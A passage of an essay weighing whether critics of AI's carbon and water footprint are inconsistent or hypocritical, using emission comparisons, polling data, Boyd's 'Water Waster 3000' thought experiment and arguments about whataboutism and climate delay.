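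That makes streaming's emissions 100 to 200 times higher. Using Masley's figure of 0.28 grams per prompt, they are 30 to 60 times higher. But Wickham's coding agents emit about 49 kilograms a month, at least 12 times as much as the streaming. So the charge of inconsistency can be fair when a Netflix viewer scolds someone for asking a chatbot about dinner, but unfair when the viewer scolds a programmer who runs agents all day.

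### Hypocrisy, ranking and motive

Someone who calls a critic of AI inconsistent may mean that the critic is a hypocrite, has ranked the harms wrongly, or really objects to something else, such as lost jobs, copied art or the companies themselves. Only the second claim is relevant to how much harm AI does.

Suppose a frequent flyer says that data centres are keeping coal plants open in Virginia. Whether that is true doesn't depend on how often the speaker flies. Philosophers call the reply "you do it too" a *tu quoque*, and Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, agrees that the textbook version is irrelevant. But he thinks hypocrisy can be indirect evidence that speakers are insincere, don't know the subject or propose something impracticable.

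Impracticability seems the most relevant of these to AI. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental impact of AI* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) describes Gedeon Kebede, a computer science student who objects to the water data centres use but feels pressured to use AI to compete for jobs. His case is better evidence that abstaining puts some people at a disadvantage than that he is a hypocrite. That disadvantage is a reason to put the demand to companies instead.

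Hypocrisy also affects who may blame whom. Fritz and Miller, in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*, set out a widely accepted condition that people have standing to blame someone for breaking a norm only if they aren't hypocritical about blame for breaking that norm. Standing therefore depends on the norm in question. If it is "don't emit carbon for pleasure", someone who flies to the beach every summer without guilt lacks standing to blame a friend for using a chatbot. Someone who feels just as bad about their own flights arguably has standing. A critic without standing can still be right about the emissions.

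A claim about ranking is different because anyone can check it. Someone who thinks a year of ordinary prompts is worse for the climate than a flight is wrong, even if they have never flown. Flying also has the larger total, since aircraft currently emit about 15 times as much CO2 as AI-focused data centres. But this shows only that AI emits less than flying, not that it is harmless.

### The Water Waster 3000

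In *The AI Water Issue Is Fake*, Masley, the best-known user of such comparisons, equates the water used to make a pair of jeans with that used by 5.4 million prompts, and the water used to make one sheet of paper with that used by 2,550. Boyd (2026), in *AI and the Water Wasting Machine*, an article for the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, does not dispute the numbers but asks whether they defeat the moral complaint.

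Boyd imagines a product called the Water Waster 3000, which uses drinking water to spin a wheel. The wheel isn't connected to anything, although some people enjoy watching it. He expects people to call this a waste whether the machine uses one gallon a day, a hundred or a thousand. Pointing out that other entertainments use far more water wouldn't answer the complaint, because it isn't about the amount. People need clothes, so the water used to make jeans isn't wasted. Critics who think AI produces too little of value can therefore condemn its water use and still wear jeans without being inconsistent.

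I think Boyd is right that waste is open to criticism however small it is, but how much the criticism matters depends on the amount. In his example, a person who has just bought jeans can criticise someone for leaving a tap running. A tap running at two gallons a minute wastes as much water each minute as about 7,500 prompts at 1 ml each. Wasting one prompt is much closer to letting the tap drip once or twice, which doesn't justify a word like "disaster".

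The wheel is also easy to condemn because Boyd has given it almost no value. A garden fountain moves water around for people to look at, and few neighbours object to one that loses a gallon a day, though they might if it lost a thousand. So once a machine has some value, the amount of water it uses matters again.

Boyd accepts that a chatbot isn't the same as his machine. He suggests that people need something like "value-per-milliliter", with a line above which the use is worth it, but he thinks the disputes over AI's water use make this practically impossible to calculate. The calculation isn't so hard for an ordinary prompt, at least for carbon. At the US Environmental Protection Agency's $190 a tonne, Masley's 0.28 grams does about a two-hundredth of a cent of damage. For someone whose time is worth $10 an hour, the answer makes up for that if it saves a fiftieth of a second. If the true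 damage were a hundred times higher, the answer would have to save two seconds. A typical agent task does about a cent of damage, so it would have to save about four seconds.

Almost any answer that somebody wanted passes this test, while text that nobody reads and agents left running on pointless jobs fail it. The test also doesn't account for who bears the harm. The person who gets the answer may live far from the people who breathe the exhaust from the turbines in Southaven, and those people aren't compensated by the answer's value to someone else.

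Some critics think AI's output has negative value because they believe it floods the internet with rubbish or takes away people's work. No improvement in efficiency would satisfy them. Their position is coherent, but the harm they have in mind is mostly not environmental, so they need to argue for it separately.

### Does popularity prove value?

The billions of prompts sent to AI each day are some evidence against Boyd that it is useful, because people tend to stop using a product that gives them nothing. But most Americans who use AI rely on free chatbots, so their use shows that AI is worth their time, not that they would pay for it. The totals can also include answers that nobody requested. Some people, like Kebede, use AI only to keep up with others who use it, so part of what each person gains may cancel out.

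Surveys show less enthusiasm for AI than its usage figures might suggest. In YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), 12% of Americans called AI's effect on their own lives very positive, compared with 24% for television and 39% for computers. AI has had much less time to become useful, so this is weak evidence about its eventual worth.

Defenders who excuse AI because it is popular also weaken their own charge that its critics are inconsistent. If mass use proves that something is worth its footprint, then beef and flying are worth theirs too, and critics do nothing wrong by accepting them.

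Boyd admits that golf is a harder case for him, because it meets no practical need, yet in the Phoenix area it uses over 30 times as much water as data centres do. He answers that a critic of AI can think golf is wasteful too. He adds that if having an environmental footprint disqualified people from criticising, nobody could criticise anything except extreme cases.

That protects the critic's right to speak, but it doesn't explain why golf gets so much less criticism. Molly Taft, in the WIRED article that Undark republished, thinks people who buy burgers and T-shirts without a second thought are angry about AI because they reject the premise that it is worth any water. She also says treating AI differently isn't entirely unjustified, since golf course owners aren't winning big concessions from the Trump administration or promising to put most people out of work. These are good reasons to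 watch the AI industry closely, but they have very little to do with water.

### Reasons for treating AI differently

Critics have better environmental reasons for singling out AI. A consistent critic would apply each of them to other activities as well.

AI is new, so governments can still attach conditions to data centres that haven't been built. They can do the same for a new runway, which also commits a country to decades of emissions. Climate campaigners tend to treat the two alike. Friends of the Earth, which wants to slow data centre building, also went to court over a third runway at Heathrow. Someone who wants a moratorium on data centres but welcomes a bigger local airport needs a reason other than newness. Newness also justifies pressing planners and companies, but not scolding people who use chatbots.

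Like AI, cryptocurrency has disputed benefits and runs on buildings full of power-hungry chips. Some prominent critics of AI are clearly consistent about the two. De Vries was estimating Bitcoin's electricity use years before he turned to AI, and Joshi says the data centre behind Grok is closer to Bitcoin mining than to video streaming. The public is less consistent. In AP-NORC's *Public attitudes toward climate policy, technology, and the environment* (2025), 29% of Americans were highly concerned about cryptocurrency's environmental impact, 12 points fewer than for AI.

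AI's fast growth is a weaker reason to single it out if the concern is total CO2, because an ordinary year's growth in flying can add as much as a year's growth in AI. It is a stronger reason for someone who expects AI to keep growing at that rate for a decade. Critics of AI's growth can still welcome electric cars, another fast-growing use of electricity, because they replace petrol.

Some AI use is imposed on people. *Imposing AI* (2025), the research on pushy software that Joshi cites, also argues that companies use new AI features as an occasion to raise subscription prices, so users pay for the companies' gamble. Joshi compares imposed AI with plastic packaging and ever-larger cars, which he says manufacturers also foisted on their customers, and he wants campaigners to target the manufacturers in all three cases. Autoplaying video is imposed too, but it seems to attract much less environmental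 anger.

A critic could fairly answer that each of these examples shares only some of AI's features. Cryptocurrency is new and disputed, but it isn't added to people's search engines without their asking. Runways, unlike AI, expand slowly. It may be reasonable to give extra scrutiny to an industry that has all four features, though that doesn't make its present emissions any larger.

### Whether real critics fit the charge

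Polling is the best evidence that many people rank the harms wrongly. AP-NORC's *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (2026) reports that 53% of adults were extremely or very concerned in July, up from 41% in 2025. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share rose from 38% to 60%. Only about three in ten felt the same about meat production or air travel, according to Ramakrishnan and Sanders.

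Even if everyone who is highly concerned about meat is also highly concerned about AI, that leaves more than 20 of the 53 points. So at least about four in ten of the people who are highly concerned about AI are not highly concerned about meat, and might fit the charge. This doesn't make them hypocrites, because the poll didn't ask whether they criticize anyone, and some may be vegetarians who worry less about what other people eat. Their concern may also reflect where they think AI is heading rather than a ranking of today's emissions.

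Party differences slightly weaken the charge of inconsistency. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that in 2025 Democrats were more concerned than Republicans about every industry in the poll, and that the gap was smallest for AI, at 13 points. By 2026 about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were highly concerned about AI, roughly doubling the gap. Much of the new worry therefore comes from the party whose members also worry more about flights and meat. These party averages don't show whether the same individuals worry about all three.

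Much of the misranking is probably due to ignorance. In *From Perception to Action* (2026), 88% of 77 chatbot users misjudged how much energy AI uses, some too high and some too low, although they claimed to be well informed. Others may not be thinking about individual use. ADM+S Centre's *Australians aware of AI’s environmental costs* (2026) describes a study in which many people knew that generative AI has an environmental impact, but few had considered what their own use adds to it.

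Americans' policy preferences single out AI less than their worries do. About two-thirds support making data centres use clean energy, and 63% support incentives for new renewable energy projects in general. Someone who holds both views wants data centres to use clean energy along with the rest of the grid.

The charge of inconsistency fits organised campaigners least well. Joshi looked for climate groups that scold people over prompts and found none. That is only one person's search, but he also says that many large groups are staying out of the data centre debate, and that he is horrified by how many of his colleagues rely on chatbots themselves. The Center for Biological Diversity, which does campaign against data centres, also urges Americans to eat less meat. The charge fits some of the strangers Masley met at parties and some people on Bluesky better, although nobody seems to have surveyed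 how those people eat or travel.

### When the objection is really about something else

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why the AI Water Issue Has Nothing to Do With Water* argues that complaints about water serve a psychological need. The complaint is easy to picture, requires no understanding of AI, and is safe to make because everyone favours clean water. The newsletter also accuses critics of caring only about the footprint of technologies they dislike or don't yet enjoy. Most of this is speculation about critics' motives, and the newsletter concedes that motives matter little if an argument is sound.

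Foster, another newsletter writer, thinks critics turned to the environment when their complaints about stolen art became harder to press. But environmental concerns about AI came years before the quarrel over AI art. Emma Strubell estimated in 2019 that training one language model could emit as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes, a figure that has been widely quoted.

There is better evidence that much opposition to AI is moral. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Depending on the use, 6% to 44% were opposed, and most opponents gave answers suggesting that neither the consequences nor the scale would change their minds. Those who saw the issue as moral still tended to defend their view in practical terms. The researchers invited participants back 75 and 573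 days later for a task in which AI would help them, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on moralising used AI 42% less.

This would explain why a correct figure for a prompt's energy or water use so often fails to end an argument. But the study measured opposition to AI in general. More people worry about AI's environmental impact than oppose AI, so many of those who worry may have no moral objection to it.

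The environment is often one of several reasons people refuse AI. *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) sorted the ethical reasons scientists who program gave for not using it. The environment came up 25 times, objections to the companies and their practices 24 times, and general mistrust 13 times. *The Unbearable Lightness of Prompting* (2025), about teaching design, suggests that educators who refuse AI may not separate these reasons even in their own minds.

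Having several reasons to object to AI is normal and doesn't make any of them false. But someone who mainly objects to AI companies copying artists' work would do better to say so, because energy figures have no bearing on that objection.

### Pointing to something worse

Defenders of AI can make the opposite mistake and answer every criticism by naming a bigger polluter. *How 'discourses of delay' are used to slow climate action* (Lamb, 2020) lists this "whataboutism" among twelve common arguments for delaying climate policy. One example is the far-right party AfD's claim that fully meeting Germany's emissions-cutting target would prevent at most 0.000653°C of warming. Supporters of airport expansion in Britain similarly say that each airport produces only a few per cent of aviation emissions. Any source looks trivial if the total is divided finely enough, and if everyone accepted this argument,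 nobody would cut emissions.

Lamb grants that such arguments contain a grain of truth, and that it isn't always clear whether the person making them wants delay. Looking at the purpose of the comparison helps. When Masley tells people to worry about their heating before their chatbot, he is trying to direct limited effort to where it does the most good. The leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, used a similar comparison for another purpose. According to Undark, they wrote in an article for Fox News that AI's water use was minimal and "less than America's golf courses". One of them, the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, was also promoting a data centre in Arizona that local people opposed partly because of its water use. Comparing AI with the nation's golf courses doesn't help those people judge whether their own water supply is big enough.

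The despair McKibben describes, that AI will use up all the clean energy, can also give critics of AI an excuse for doing nothing about anything else. A household that replaces its gas boiler with a heat pump burns less gas whether or not anyone builds another data centre.
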